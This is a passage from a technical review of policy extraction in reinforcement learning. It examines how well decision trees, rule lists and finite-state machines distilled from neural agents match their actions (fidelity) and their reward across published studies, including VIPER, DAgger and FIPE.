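With τ = 0.9, an action is acceptable if its probability is at least 90% of the highest. The algorithm then builds an ordered list of if–then rules. It scores a candidate rule by multiplying the share of states the rule covers by how much more often its action is acceptable in those states than in the data as a whole. Suppose jumping is acceptable in 40 of 100 states. A rule that prescribes jumping in 20 states, where jumping is acceptable in 18 of them, scores 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.1. On artificial data in which either of two labels was acceptable for many points, this score led to a list of three rules, while the standard version led to seven.

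Coppens and colleagues also applied the method to a network that played a level of a Mario game, and obtained ten rules. The action in seven of them is "jump", but Mario has to move right to finish the level, so an agent following the list played badly. Using single labels produced a longer list that did about as badly, so the ties were probably not the cause. They then ran the network again, noted which of the ten rules disagreed with its actions, and added more specific rules ahead of those. The expanded list earned about as much reward as the network over 50 episodes, and the original ten rules remained as a summary.

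The method assumes that actions with similar probabilities are similarly good. Coppens and colleagues chose a learning algorithm for which this should hold, but it doesn't hold for every network. Soemers and colleagues point out that a policy trained to imitate a search program also learns to imitate the program's exploration, which gives some probability to moves just to try them out.

Small losses can also add up. Coppens and colleagues suggest applying the same threshold to Q-values if an agent has no action probabilities. Suppose moves in the six-square corridor carry no reward or penalty, docking earns 10 points, and γ = 0.99. On square 2, going right is worth 9.90 and going left is worth 9.70, because the robot can turn round on the next move. Both pass the 90% threshold. But a copy that goes left on square 2 and right on square 1 moves back and forth forever and earns nothing. Going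 left loses only about 0.2 points if the black box chooses every later move, but here the copy chooses them. The threshold also fails if the best Q-value is negative. If it is −10, for example, the threshold is −9, which no action reaches.

### Features that the copy lacks

A tree can match an agent only if its tests can distinguish the situations that the agent treats differently. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020), in *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, studied this with two hand-written driving policies, so they knew what the trees had to recover. In their simulator, 11 cars follow the same policy around a track with junctions, and each car chooses among five levels of acceleration. The first policy was a decision tree with 39 leaves and six features, such as the car's speed and its distance to the next junction. The second used information about more of the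 nearby cars and adjusted acceleration in proportion to an error signal, which no finite tree can reproduce exactly.

They generated 308 candidate features by combining eight basic operations, such as finding the next car ahead or subtracting two speeds, and did not tell the learning algorithm which six features mattered. They recorded the cars on five tracks and balanced the data so that rare actions counted more. They then grew a large tree for each policy and pruned it to several sizes.

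Even the smallest trees matched the original policies in over 90% of test cases on average, and the next smallest in over 95%. For the second policy, agreement levelled off at about 97.5% as the trees grew. Building the trees from 308 candidate features instead of the right six lowered agreement by less than a quarter of a percentage point, except in the more heavily pruned trees.

The wrong features did far more damage. One tree received the distance, angle, speed and heading of nearby cars, which might seem sufficient to someone who doesn't know the task. It had no information about junctions, so it matched the policies less well and drove very badly. A tree trained only on the smallest track had the right features to choose from but also did badly on other tracks, probably because the smallest track produced too few arrangements of cars. A tree trained only on the largest track generalised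 well.

Bewley and colleagues then used the trees to drive for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps and counted collisions and traffic jams as failures. Moderately pruned trees averaged one or two failures when copying the first policy and three or four when copying the second. Medium-sized trees failed less often than the largest ones. Bewley later said the largest trees crashed about twice as often, even though they had more than 99.9% accuracy on unseen data. Smaller trees may drive more smoothly because they change acceleration less often, but the researchers were unsure why they failed less. With so few failures, part of the difference could also be due to chance.

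A copy can have all the right inputs and still rely on different ones from the original. In the power-grid study, the network depended most on how heavily lines were loaded, while the tree depended mostly on which parts of the grid were connected. The two kinds of information are probably correlated in the recorded states, so the tree might choose very differently from the network if the same connections occurred with unusual loads.

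### Agents with memory

An agent with memory can base its actions on what it saw earlier. Suppose a robot patrols a corridor from end to end and back. On each middle square it goes right half the time and left half the time, depending on which end it visited last. A tree whose only input is the current square can match at most half of these decisions. Adding the last end visited as an input would let it match them all.

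A finite-state machine adds memory in a readable form. It has a limited number of memory states, and each observation moves it from one state to another. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extracted such machines from recurrent networks, which store their memory as a long list of continuous numbers. They proceeded as follows:

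1. Run the network and record its memory and its internal summary of each observation.
2. Train small networks to compress these numbers into units that can only be −1, 0 or 1, and to reconstruct the originals.
3. Insert the small networks into the large one. If performance drops, adjust the combined network to match the original's action probabilities.
4. Run the result, list the distinct memory states and the transitions between them, and merge states that are logically equivalent.

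In step 3, matching the probabilities made training much more stable than matching only the chosen action.

The converted networks matched or nearly matched the original scores on four of six Atari games. On Breakout, the best converted network scored 423, while the original scored 773. After the player clears the first board, the game waits for a press of the fire button, and the converted network never pressed it. This situation was so rare in the data that the small networks had reconstructed it poorly.

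For Pong, the smallest machine had three memory states, one for each action, and the observation alone determined the next state. Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy needed no memory. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) examined Pong machines before any states were merged. One was a fixed sequence of 383 states that played perfectly without ever using an observation to choose between branches. Both descriptions can be correct because this version of Pong has no randomness. The same actions always lead to the same screens, so an agent can choose its next action either from the screen or by counting steps. We cannot determine from the recorded games which method the agent would use if something unexpected happened.

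Danesh and colleagues then removed branching points, where the observation determines which branch a machine follows. In all seven Atari games, this left a single fixed sequence without lowering the score. In LunarLander, they could remove only 11 of one machine's 195 branching points, and the score fell slightly, from 180 to 172. They acknowledge that their approach reaches its limits as tasks become more random.

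Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extracted machines whose actions and memory updates can be random. With only three memory states, these machines came close to the original neural networks in value on seven planning problems. In a simulated communication network, for example, the average return was −12.71 for the machines and −12.56 for the neural networks. Hudák and colleagues call this fidelity, but they compare returns rather than actions, so their results show similarity of value.

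In a harder setting, where one policy had to handle thousands of variants of the same task, the machines fell further behind the networks as the networks improved. The gap closed when the researchers gave the copy continuous memory instead of a few fixed states, so the limit on memory had caused it.

### More than the next action

A reader may also want to know how much an agent expects to gain from an action. *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (Liu, Schulte and colleagues, 2018) fits trees to a network's Q-values, which estimate this gain. Each action has its own tree, and each leaf estimates the Q-value with a linear formula over the state's features. The leaves can also record average rewards and the probabilities of moving to other leaves, which together form a small model of the environment. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025)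 therefore separates these trees from methods that copy the policy directly.

Fidelity here means a small error in the predicted Q-values, but even a small error can lead to the wrong action. On square 2 of the six-square corridor, the Q-values are 8 for right and 6 for left. Estimates of 6.9 for right and 7.1 for left are each off by only 1.1 but reverse the choice, while estimates of 108 and 106 are each off by 100 and still favor right. Liu and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they compared their trees with M5, an older method that also puts linear formulas in the leaves.

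| Task | Q-value error, M5 | Q-value error, Liu | Score, M5 | Score, Liu | Score, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 0.183 | 0.467 | −178.7 | −154.6 | −126.4 |
| Cart Pole | 19.1 | 13.8 | 50.0 | 145.8 | 175.5 |
| Flappy Bird | 0.016 | 0.019 | 78.3 | 97.6 | 123.4 |

M5 had the smaller error on Mountain Car and Flappy Bird but the lower score on all three tasks. When Liu and colleagues watched the games, they saw M5 and other standard trees choose poor actions in key situations, such as when the pole was tilting quickly.

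A tree can also learn relative preferences from Q-values. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) trains the probability distribution in each leaf to match the one given by the original agent's Q-values. The usual way to turn Q-values into probabilities requires a "temperature", which sets how strongly the result favours the best action, so the target depends on this setting as well as on the agent. With Q-values of 8 and 6, a temperature of 1 gives 88% and 12%, while a temperature of 10 gives 55% and 45%.

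### Unvisited states and agents that are still learning

A network produces an output for every possible input, including states that it never reaches. The corridor's black box might go left on square 1, beside the stairwell, because it never visits that square and so never learns that this is a mistake. The white box should reproduce that move if we want to know what the robot would do after someone carried it there, but not if we are building a replacement. This is a weakness of DAgger as a way of building replacements, because it trains the white box to copy the black box's actions in the states that the white box reaches, and the black box may not have learned what to do in those states.

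Researchers often send the agent into such states on purpose. Koul and colleagues made their Atari agents act at random on some steps to get more varied data, and Liu and colleagues began with random actions and gradually reduced them. Random actions improve coverage, but they also add states where the network's output may be untested.

Recordings made while an agent was still learning cause a related problem. For the comparison in the table, Liu and colleagues took the target Q-values from the finished network but the states and actions from its whole training history, so many of the situations came from early, clumsy play. M5 gave all of them equal weight, while the new method gave more weight to recent ones. They believe this is why the new method played better.

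If the agent continues to learn, the target can change quickly. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that in a typical run of a deep Q-network on Atari games, the preferred action changes in about 10% of states after a single update of the network's weights. If a tree has 95% fidelity to the network just before such an update, its fidelity just afterwards could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, by the triangle inequality. Waiting until training is nearly over may not help, because in one of the two agents the paper measured, the changes were no smaller late in training. Extraction normally assumes a fixed black box, which in practice means saving one version of the network, extracting the tree from that version and measuring fidelity against it.

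## Do fidelity and performance rise together in experiments?

On simple tasks, trees that agree more with the network usually earn more reward. On harder tasks the link is weaker, and in one experiment the copies with smaller errors played worse. Although there are many papers, they provide little evidence about this link because most measure the readable policy's reward but either omit fidelity or measure it on states that the policy did not reach by itself.

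### Two early tests

In *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies in Soft Decision Trees*, Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) distilled a network that had learned to play a Mario game into a soft decision tree. Each inner node of such a tree computes a weighted sum of all the inputs and turns it into a probability of taking the right-hand branch. Each leaf holds a probability for every action. They wanted to read the weights to see which inputs lead to which actions.

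According to Bewley, trees trained to match the network on the network's own states (F_B) earned rewards that levelled off about 30% below the network's. A tree of depth 7 earned no more than one of depth 6, despite having about twice as many nodes.

Bewley presents this as a clear illustration that optimising fidelity differs from optimising value, but I don't think the rewards alone can establish that. If F_B also stopped rising at depth 6, the two measures moved together and the trees had reached their limit. The measures diverged only if the deeper tree had a higher F_B but earned no more reward, and Bewley gives no fidelity figures.

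Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured fidelity and reward for the same trees. They trained one network on CartPole and another on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They recorded the networks' states and actions and balanced the recordings so that every action appeared equally often. They then fitted soft trees and ordinary ("hard") trees of depths 2 to 9 to predict the network's action. Besides the average reward over 100 episodes, they computed two measures of similarity:

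agreement = (number of grid states where π_W and π_B choose the same action) / (number of grid states)

value error = √( (1/m) · Σ_s [V̂_B(s) − V̂_W(s)]² ) / max_s |V̂_W(s)|

The grid's states are evenly spaced, so this agreement gives every region of the grid equal weight, however rarely either policy visits it. It therefore differs from both F_B and F_W. V̂_B(s) and V̂_W(s) are the two policies' returns in runs started from state s, and m is the number of starting states. The value error compares values state by state, whereas Bewley's similarity of value compares averages. On Mountain Car, the grid had 10,000 states for agreement and 400 for the value error.

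| Trees | Agreement with greater depth | Value error with greater depth | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, hard | Rises throughout | Rises slightly | Matches or slightly beats the network from depth 7 |
| Mountain Car, soft | Peaks at depth 5 | Barely changes | Highest at depth 5 |
| CartPole, hard | Nearly constant | Generally falls up to depth 8 | Maximum at every depth except 3 |

For hard trees on Mountain Car, value error is slightly lower in the shallow trees, while agreement and reward are both higher in the deep ones. On CartPole, value error keeps falling with depth, although nearly all the hard trees already earn the maximum reward. Agreement can also mislead, as a soft CartPole tree of depth 6 agreed with the network more often than the hard trees did but earned less than the maximum, which most of the hard trees reached.

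Dahlin and colleagues conclude that agreement predicted reward better than the value error did on Mountain Car. For CartPole, they suspect that the grid is part of the problem. Episodes start with every state variable within 0.05 of zero, but the grid extends to the positions and angles at which an episode ends, so a good policy rarely reaches many of its states. The grid also leaves out many states that every policy reaches, because its speeds stop at 0.05 and a single push in the standard simulator changes the cart's speed by about 0.2.

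### Ten tasks and no fidelity figure

Ringer and Tokic compared trees with networks on ten tasks. They used a method from *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that distills trained networks into editable, tree-shaped programs. They fitted the trees to the networks' recorded decisions, then measured reward but not fidelity. Higher scores in the table are better, even when they are negative.

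| Task | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −86 | −84 |
| CartPole | 488 | 500 |
| Mountain Car | −102 | −101 |
| Mountain Car, continuous actions | 94 | 94 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Pendulum | −207 | −174 |
| LunarLander | 233 | 149 |
| LunarLander, continuous actions | 236 | 262 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker2d | 1,815 | 3,917 |

On the first five tasks, the tree's score was within 3% of the network's. The trees did much worse on the two simulated running and walking robots, where their scores were 56% and 46% of the networks'. The Walker2d tree still scored above 1,500, which Ringer and Tokic chose as a sign of stable walking, so a tree can "solve" a task with less than half its network's score.

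Ringer and Tokic think the limit of 1,024 leaves probably explains the two large losses. This is plausible, since the half-cheetah tree of Bastani and colleagues had nearly 4,900 leaves and lost only about 4% of its network's return. But the network of Bastani and colleagues was much weaker, and their tree earned less than Ringer and Tokic's smaller one. The simulators may also have differed. The percentage of the network's return that a tree keeps depends on how good the network is, so it is a poor way to compare trees across papers.

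Drift could also explain the losses. If the trees learned only from states that the networks visited, they may have copied the running gait well but failed after the first stumble. Fidelity figures would help distinguish these explanations. A tree too small to represent the network would match it poorly even on states the network visits, whereas a tree that drifts would match it well on those states but poorly on the states it reaches itself.

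As Ringer and Tokic pruned the tree for LunarLander with continuous actions, its score fell from 237 with 1,024 leaves to 137 with 121, but a later version with 32 leaves scored 206. The standard deviations between episodes were roughly 90 to 160, so part of this pattern may be chance. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning sometimes removes branches that had overfitted. We can't tell whether the 32-leaf tree also matched the network's behaviour more closely or landed in a different way.

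### Smaller errors, worse play

Green and Sheppard, in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, found the sharpest mismatch between fidelity and performance. They used Liu and colleagues' trees, which predict a network's Q-values with a linear formula in each leaf. For each of three tasks, they trained two networks to the same target score. They called a network more robust if its Q-values could take more random noise before its score fell.

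They then fitted trees to each network, using states reached by a mixture of chosen and random actions, and tried four combinations of pruning methods. They measured the median error of the predicted Q-values on 10,000 further transitions and ran each tree for 100 episodes. The table shows the range across the four combinations.

| Task and network | Q-value error | Trees' score | Network's score | Random play |
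|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, less robust | 1.13 to 3.30 | 15 to 19 | 500 | 21 |
| Cart Pole, more robust | 1.31 to 1.60 | 54 to 75 | 500 | 21 |
| Mountain Car, less robust | 131 to 158 | −200 | −147 | −200 |
| Mountain Car, more robust | 462 to 497 | −156 to −153 | −141 | −200 |
| Acrobot, less robust | 25.3 to 25.9 | −397 to −306 | −78 | −500 |
| Acrobot, more robust | 20.7 to 22.0 | −352 to −247 | −75 | −500 |

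A Mountain Car score of −200 means the car ran out of time before it reached the goal. The trees that copied the less robust network's Q-values had about a third of the others' error but typically failed to reach the goal. On Cart Pole, pruning reduced the error of one set of trees from 3.30 to 1.20, but their score fell from 19 to 17, no better than random play.

Green and Sheppard conclude that a tree usually plays better if it copies a robust network, although the Acrobot results are mixed. They attribute this to drift. The tree's errors lead to states where the less robust network never learned a good policy, so copying the network accurately in those states doesn't help. If they are right, even a high F_W would not have made these trees play well.

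The Q-value errors should be interpreted with some caution. In Mountain Car, each step earns a reward of −1 and later rewards are discounted by γ = 0.99, so every true Q-value lies between −100 and 0. An error of 480 is possible only if the network's or the tree's Q-values are far outside that range. Such errors need not change which action ranks highest. If one network's Q-values are three times as spread out as another's, errors three times as large do no more harm. That network would also tolerate three times as much noise and so count as more robust. Dividing each error by the gap between the network's two highest Q-values would make the comparison fairer.

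The error figures also describe the average prediction of five trees, while each tree played alone. An average usually has smaller errors than the individual predictions, so the trees that played were probably less faithful than the table suggests. Neither problem affects the scores, which still differ greatly between trees fitted to two networks that play about equally well.

### What drives the measures apart

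An extracted policy can match the agent in most states and still perform worse because of a few serious errors. Coppens and colleagues (2021) give a small example, which Nowé (2025) reproduces in the slides *When RL and Control meet*. An agent walks across a grid of 20 by 20 cells to the top right corner. It loses 1 point for each step and 10 for entering one of a few muddy cells near the centre. Two rules capture most of an optimal policy: go right until the last column, then go up. Coppens and colleagues then refined the two rules into seven, which behave optimally.

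Working through both lists shows that they choose different actions in only four of the 400 cells, all in or next to the mud. The two simple rules agree with an optimal policy on 99% of the grid, but an agent following them from directly left of the mud walks into it. Coppens and colleagues chose what to refine based on performance rather than accuracy, which makes sense because agreement could rise by only one percentage point.

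Ringer and Tokic found the same problem when pruning trees. Their most successful method first removes the nodes that the tree visits least often when it is in control. Removing a node that the tree passes through on 1% of steps can directly change its action on at most 1% of steps, but they found that some rarely visited nodes are crucial to the reward. Their method therefore runs the tree again after each batch of cuts and rejects cuts that lower the reward too much. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) addresses the problem during training by fitting the tree to maximise estimated reward instead of agreement, with more weight on disastrous actions.

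The best evidence on drift is Kohler and colleagues' comparison of cloning with DAgger, which used the same networks, kinds of copy and number of training samples for both methods. DAgger's copies earned higher rewards on both the classic control tasks and the simulated robots, probably because they were trained on the copy's own states. Kohler and colleagues offer the same explanation, but they report only rewards, not agreement rates, so we can't tell whether DAgger's copies had a higher F_W, or whether they gave up some F_B to get it.

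Kohler and colleagues also found that performance depended heavily on the task. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the original network scores 1, the typical copy scored roughly 0.8 to 0.9 on classic control, but no more than about a third on the robot tasks and about a fifth on Atari games. On the Atari game Seaquest, where 180 numbers describe each state, none of the copies reached the score that counted as solving the game. On Pong, however, sufficiently simple policies were the only ones that solved the game, and Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalise.

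Missing inputs also limit fidelity. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, extracted trees from networks that steer a team of five to seven drones. Trees given the 14 raw numbers that each drone observes matched the networks on 78.2% of recorded decisions. Trees given 50 features designed for the task, such as the distance to the nearest target, matched them on 97.9% of decisions held back from training. The remaining 2.1% still amounts to about four disagreements per drone over a 200-step episode, before counting any drift.

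Trees also control motion differently from networks. The medium-sized driving trees of Bewley and colleagues may have crashed less than the largest ones because they changed acceleration less often. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, found the opposite effect on smoothness. Their network balanced a pole on a cart by applying a continuously variable force. They added noise to its actions so that the recordings would include near-failures, then fitted a tree of depth 7 to predict its force. Besides the usual measurements, the tree received a "physics-aware" feature, the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular velocity, which helps predict where the pole is heading.

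Al-Tamari and Kadour's main criterion was closed-loop success, which required the tree to keep the pole up for 1,000 steps by itself. It did so in all 50 test episodes, and its return equalled the network's. But the tree switched rapidly between pushing left and pushing right, while the network used smooth, finely graded forces. The return doesn't reflect this difference because the reward is one point for every step that the pole stays up. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that such switching could wear out a real machine.

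They also name two fidelity measures: R², which measures how closely the tree's force tracks the network's, and the mean squared difference between the two forces. They give no value for either, only a plot of both policies' forces on the same recorded states. They also report that the pole swings about 0.5 radians to each side but put the failure limit at about 0.21 radians, so the two figures can't both be right.

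Finally, many disagreements do not reduce performance. In the power-grid study by Dmitruka and Freivalds, the tree's agreement with the network was 15 percentage points higher than the forest's, yet the tree and forest earned mean rewards of 5,584 and 5,581, both above the network's 4,530. Over 100 episodes, they kept the grid running for 472,802 and 472,804 steps, respectively. These similar totals suggest that the two models behaved almost identically when controlling the grid.

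### When they do rise together

Fidelity and reward rose together in CarRacing, a game in which a car must complete a lap of a track seen from above. Dahlin and colleagues trained one network on each of three tracks and recorded ten episodes per network. They fitted trees to 90% of the recorded frames and measured agreement on the other 10%, which estimates F_B. Trees of depth 16 or more agreed almost perfectly with the networks and matched their scores. Another network could drive on all three tracks. The tree needed a depth of 20 to match that network's score, and by that depth agreement was above 99%. Dahlin and colleagues also tried kernel machines, which choose an action by comparing the current frame with stored examples. Kernel machines with agreement of about 60% or less could not drive usefully.

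This task makes it easy for the two measures to agree. The car always starts at the same point on a fixed track with no randomness, so a copy that chooses the same action as the network at every frame of the network's lap will drive exactly the same lap. The ten recorded episodes on each track may even have been identical, since the total frame counts for the three tracks (2,310, 2,500 and 3,320) are all divisible by ten. If so, the training data contained copies of nearly all the test frames, and the near-perfect agreement is weak evidence of how the trees would handle a new situation.

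Agreement and reward also rose together for the hard trees on Mountain Car. In both cases, the researchers enlarged one kind of tree and kept the task, network and data the same. A larger tree can then correct some of a smaller tree's errors without introducing many new ones.

The link between fidelity and performance was less reliable between different kinds of model, such as the soft and hard trees on CartPole or the tree and the forest on the power grid. It also did not hold between trees copied from different networks. Such models can make quite different errors, and the model that makes more errors may make less harmful ones. A fidelity percentage is therefore more useful for tuning the size of a tree than for choosing between methods.

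### What the missing measurements hide

The table shows what the main studies trained on and how they measured fidelity. All of them also measured the copy's reward.

| Study | Training states | Fidelity measure | States used to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahlin and colleagues | The network's | Action agreement, value error | Uniform grid, or held-out recordings for CarRacing |
| Ringer and Tokic | The network's | None | None |
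| Kohler and colleagues | The network's, plus the copies' own for DAgger | None | None |
| Green and Sheppard | Reached partly by random actions | Q-value error | Further transitions gathered in the same way |
| Al-Tamari and Kadour | The network's, with noise added to its actions | A plot without figures | Recorded states |

None of the five studies reports F_W. Without it, a low reward is hard to interpret, because the copy may have reached states where it no longer matches the network, or it may have matched the network almost everywhere and made one disastrous mistake. The remedy for the first problem is to train on states the copy itself visits, and the remedy for the second is to give critical states more weight.

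A high reward is just as ambiguous when fidelity isn't reported. If the F_W of Ringer and Tokic's LunarLander tree was 98%, the tree probably flies much as the network does but avoids a few bad moves, and comparing the two at those moves would show what the network does wrong. If its F_W was 60%, the tree has its own way of landing. The comparison of VIPER and DAgger on Pong also lacks a fidelity figure.

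We also cannot calculate how strongly fidelity and reward are correlated across these studies, because two have no fidelity measure, one has only a plot, and the other two used different measures on different kinds of states. *CDT (2020)*, a paper on another kind of soft tree, states that explaining a black box by imitating it with trees is inherently unstable. Ringer and Tokic's table has only one tree per task, so it may be a poor guide to what the same method would produce if run again.

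The five studies could have added F_W with little extra work. They all ran the copy in a simulator and had the trained network available, so they only needed to record the network's choice at each step alongside the copy's.

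## Should extraction aim at fidelity, at value, or at both?

Bewley thinks that a project should aim at fidelity or at value, but never at both. He takes Zhou's distinction between understanding a black box and replacing it, and applies it to agents. Several later methods nevertheless combine the two measures. Some of these still measure fidelity, but give more weight to disagreements that lose more reward. Others add reward and agreement, which requires deciding how many points of reward a disagreement is worth.

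### Building an agent or interpreting one

If the aim is to build a white box agent, a readable policy that earns a high return, Bewley would optimise value alone. He would still use the trained black-box network to guide the tree, especially early on, because reinforcement learning commonly takes tens of millions of samples and suits decision trees badly. Trees have no smooth loss for gradient methods to follow. Researchers can run the tree, see where it does badly and query the network there. These selective queries make the tree a less exact copy of the network, but that doesn't matter for this aim. Once the tree performs well enough, researchers can discard the network.

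Someone interpreting a black-box agent intends to keep using that agent. Bewley calls the white box a "scientific instrument" for this purpose. He would optimise some version of fidelity, usually F_B, and show where the white box is uncertain. He sees no reason to run this white box as a controller.

He objects to combining the aims in one loss function, because a loss that covered every version of fidelity and value would be very complicated and the resulting white box would probably satisfy nobody. He also objects to training for one measure and testing on another, which he finds in four papers, including one of his own. Training a tree for fidelity does not favour a high return, so the tree may earn a high return or a low one.

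Some researchers treat fidelity and value as separate aims. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) extracts several sets of rules from one agent and recommends one set for explaining the agent and another for replacing it. The first predicts the agent's actions with about 80% accuracy and earns a reward of 10.10. The second is only 70% accurate but earns 10.88, close to the agent's own 11.08.

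### When imitation is the wrong tool

Bewley suggests imitation as a way of building agents, but imitation can aim at the wrong policy if no readable model can express the teacher's. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a driving task. A car travels 50 units along a three-lane road, and its only input is its position. It earns one point per unit, or 0.9 in lane 1. Lanes 2 and 3 contain potholes, each of which subtracts 5 points.

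The potholes are at least one unit apart and a move covers at most one unit, so either lane 2 or lane 3 is always clear. A perfect driver switches between them, never uses lane 1 and scores about 50 points. A tree with one leaf always chooses the same lane. Lanes 2 and 3 each have about 17 potholes, so a tree that chooses lane 2 scores roughly −33 points, while one that chooses lane 1 scores 45 even though it never agrees with the perfect driver.

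A tree that learns from the perfect driver's actions can't find the policy of staying in lane 1, because no training example has the label "lane 1". Giving more weight to states where a mistake loses more reward, as VIPER does, doesn't help either. In the experiments, VIPER still fitted its shallow trees to the expert's actions, and they earned little reward. The trees that Topin and colleagues optimised directly for reward stayed in lane 1 when they were too shallow to avoid the potholes.

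### Optimising the tree directly

Topin and colleagues add feature tests to the agent's task. Before each move, the agent has only the full range of each feature. It can test whether a feature is above some threshold, which narrows the range but incurs a small penalty, or it can take a real action, which resets the ranges. In the six-square corridor, it might start with a range of 0 to 5 for the square's number, find that the number is below 4, and go right.

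If the agent's choices depend only on the ranges, its policy is a decision tree, with questions as inner nodes and real actions as leaves. A neural network can therefore learn the policy, and following both answers to every question recovers the exact tree. The penalty also discourages needless questions. In a production task with seven items, all methods earned close to the best possible reward, but VIPER's trees were about six levels deep and the directly optimised ones about four.

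Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, search for the best tree of a given size. Their method needs a complete description of the task, including every transition probability. Let x(s, a) be the discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, which is the occupancy measure from earlier. They solve

maximise Σ_{s,a} x(s, a) · r(s, a)

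subject to Σ_a x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ · Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) · x(s′, a′) for every state s

where r(s, a) is the expected reward and p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s. The constraint makes the visits to each state equal the starts there plus the arrivals from other states. Further constraints set x(s, a) to zero unless a tree of the chosen size selects a in s. A standard solver then searches for the best tree, and also computes an upper limit on what any tree of that size could earn. When the two meet, it has proved that the tree is optimal.

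Direct optimisation was compared with VIPER on 13 tasks, using trees of at most eight leaves and giving VIPER an optimal teacher. After two hours, direct optimisation had a higher return on eight tasks, the same on three and a lower one on two. It had proved its tree optimal on seven tasks. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and the best policy of any size scores 1.

| Task | VIPER | Direct optimisation |
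|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| XOR | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Blackjack | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.80 | 0.43 |

In the frozen lake tasks, the agent has to avoid holes on a slippery grid. On the largest grid, VIPER used leaves for the right-hand side, which the optimal teacher often visited but the small tree did not, so too few remained to avoid the holes on the left.

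The compared methods differ in how they search as well as in their objective, so imitation doesn't explain every gap between them. In the XOR task, each action is either right or wrong and a small tree can express the perfect policy, so copying the teacher is the right target. But VIPER's tree learner chooses one split at a time, which is known to work badly on XOR patterns. In tic-tac-toe, the solver's search was the weak point instead, because 2,424 states were too many for it to find a good tree in two hours.

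A later method by the same researchers needs only a simulator. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) run a tree for 10,000 steps, calculate how its action probabilities should change to raise the return, and fit a new tree to the changed probabilities. They repeat this 1,500 times. With trees of up to 16 leaves on 17 tasks, VIPER had the higher average return on ten and their method on seven. They conclude that the two perform similarly on average.

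VIPER did badly where its teacher was poor. In the tiger task, the teacher scored 0.19, VIPER 0.27 and the direct method 1.00. On the largest frozen lake, VIPER's 0.62 nearly matched its teacher's 0.64, while the direct method reached 0.15. Direct optimisation has the right objective for building an agent, but Vos and Verwer acknowledge that it can get stuck on a poor tree. Imitation is often an easier search problem, so it can produce a better tree despite its less suitable objective.

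*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) also trains ordinary trees without a teacher, using a reinforcement-learning algorithm commonly used for neural networks. Fidelity is undefined here because there is no black box to compare the tree with, so these methods pursue only Bewley's first aim.

### Subtracting disagreement from return

Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that existing methods care too much about reward to explain the black box well. Their method, FIPE, scores a white box by

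U_t(s) − η · (π_B(a|s) − π_W(a|s))²

where U_t(s) is the return from step t onward and the squared term compares the probabilities that the two policies give to an action. A larger η puts more emphasis on fidelity. After each round, FIPE compares the new tree with the old one on this score and keeps the better of the two. It also maintains a library of up to ten trees, ranked by short tests.

They tested it on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, including three marines against three and eight against eight. The last row uses a support vector machine, a classifier much harder to read than a small tree.

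| Method | Wins, 3 marines | Agreement, 3 marines | Wins, 8 marines | Agreement, 8 marines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, tree | 77.2% | 71.7% | 22.8% | 76.7% |
| VIPER, tree | 77.8% | 66.0% | 0.7% | 76.5% |
| FIPE, tree | 87.7% | 89.3% | 24.0% | 79.1% |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 86.2% | 90.3% | 78.8% | 76.9% |

FIPE's trees had the highest win rate and the highest agreement of the three kinds of tree in both battles. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fidelity term, because the library of competing trees could also have helped. In the battle with eight marines, agreement varied by less than three percentage points across the three kinds, while the win rate varied from almost zero to 79%.

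Liu, Chen and Tan also report a combined score, the average of agreement and rescaled reward. Bewley warned about this kind of compromise. A white box that scores 0.9 for reward and 0.5 for agreement gets the same combined score as one with the two figures swapped, although the first would be a better replacement for the black box and the second a better explanation of it.

The choice of η is similarly arbitrary. Suppose one tree earns 8 points and disagrees with the black box on half its steps, while another earns 6 and never disagrees. If both policies are deterministic, each disagreement carries a penalty of η, so the average scores are 8 − 0.5η and 6. The first tree scores higher if η is below 4, and the second if η is above 4. If the designer multiplied all rewards by ten, this threshold would rise to 40, even though the task and both trees stayed the same.

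Liu, Chen and Tan argue that the penalty doesn't reduce the return in the long run, because the white box approaches the black box as the data grow. But a small tree may never get close to the black box, however much data it has. They acknowledge that their white boxes win less often than the original agent and so can't fully replace it. They also assume that the black box and the task stay fixed during extraction.

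### Using agreement to protect value

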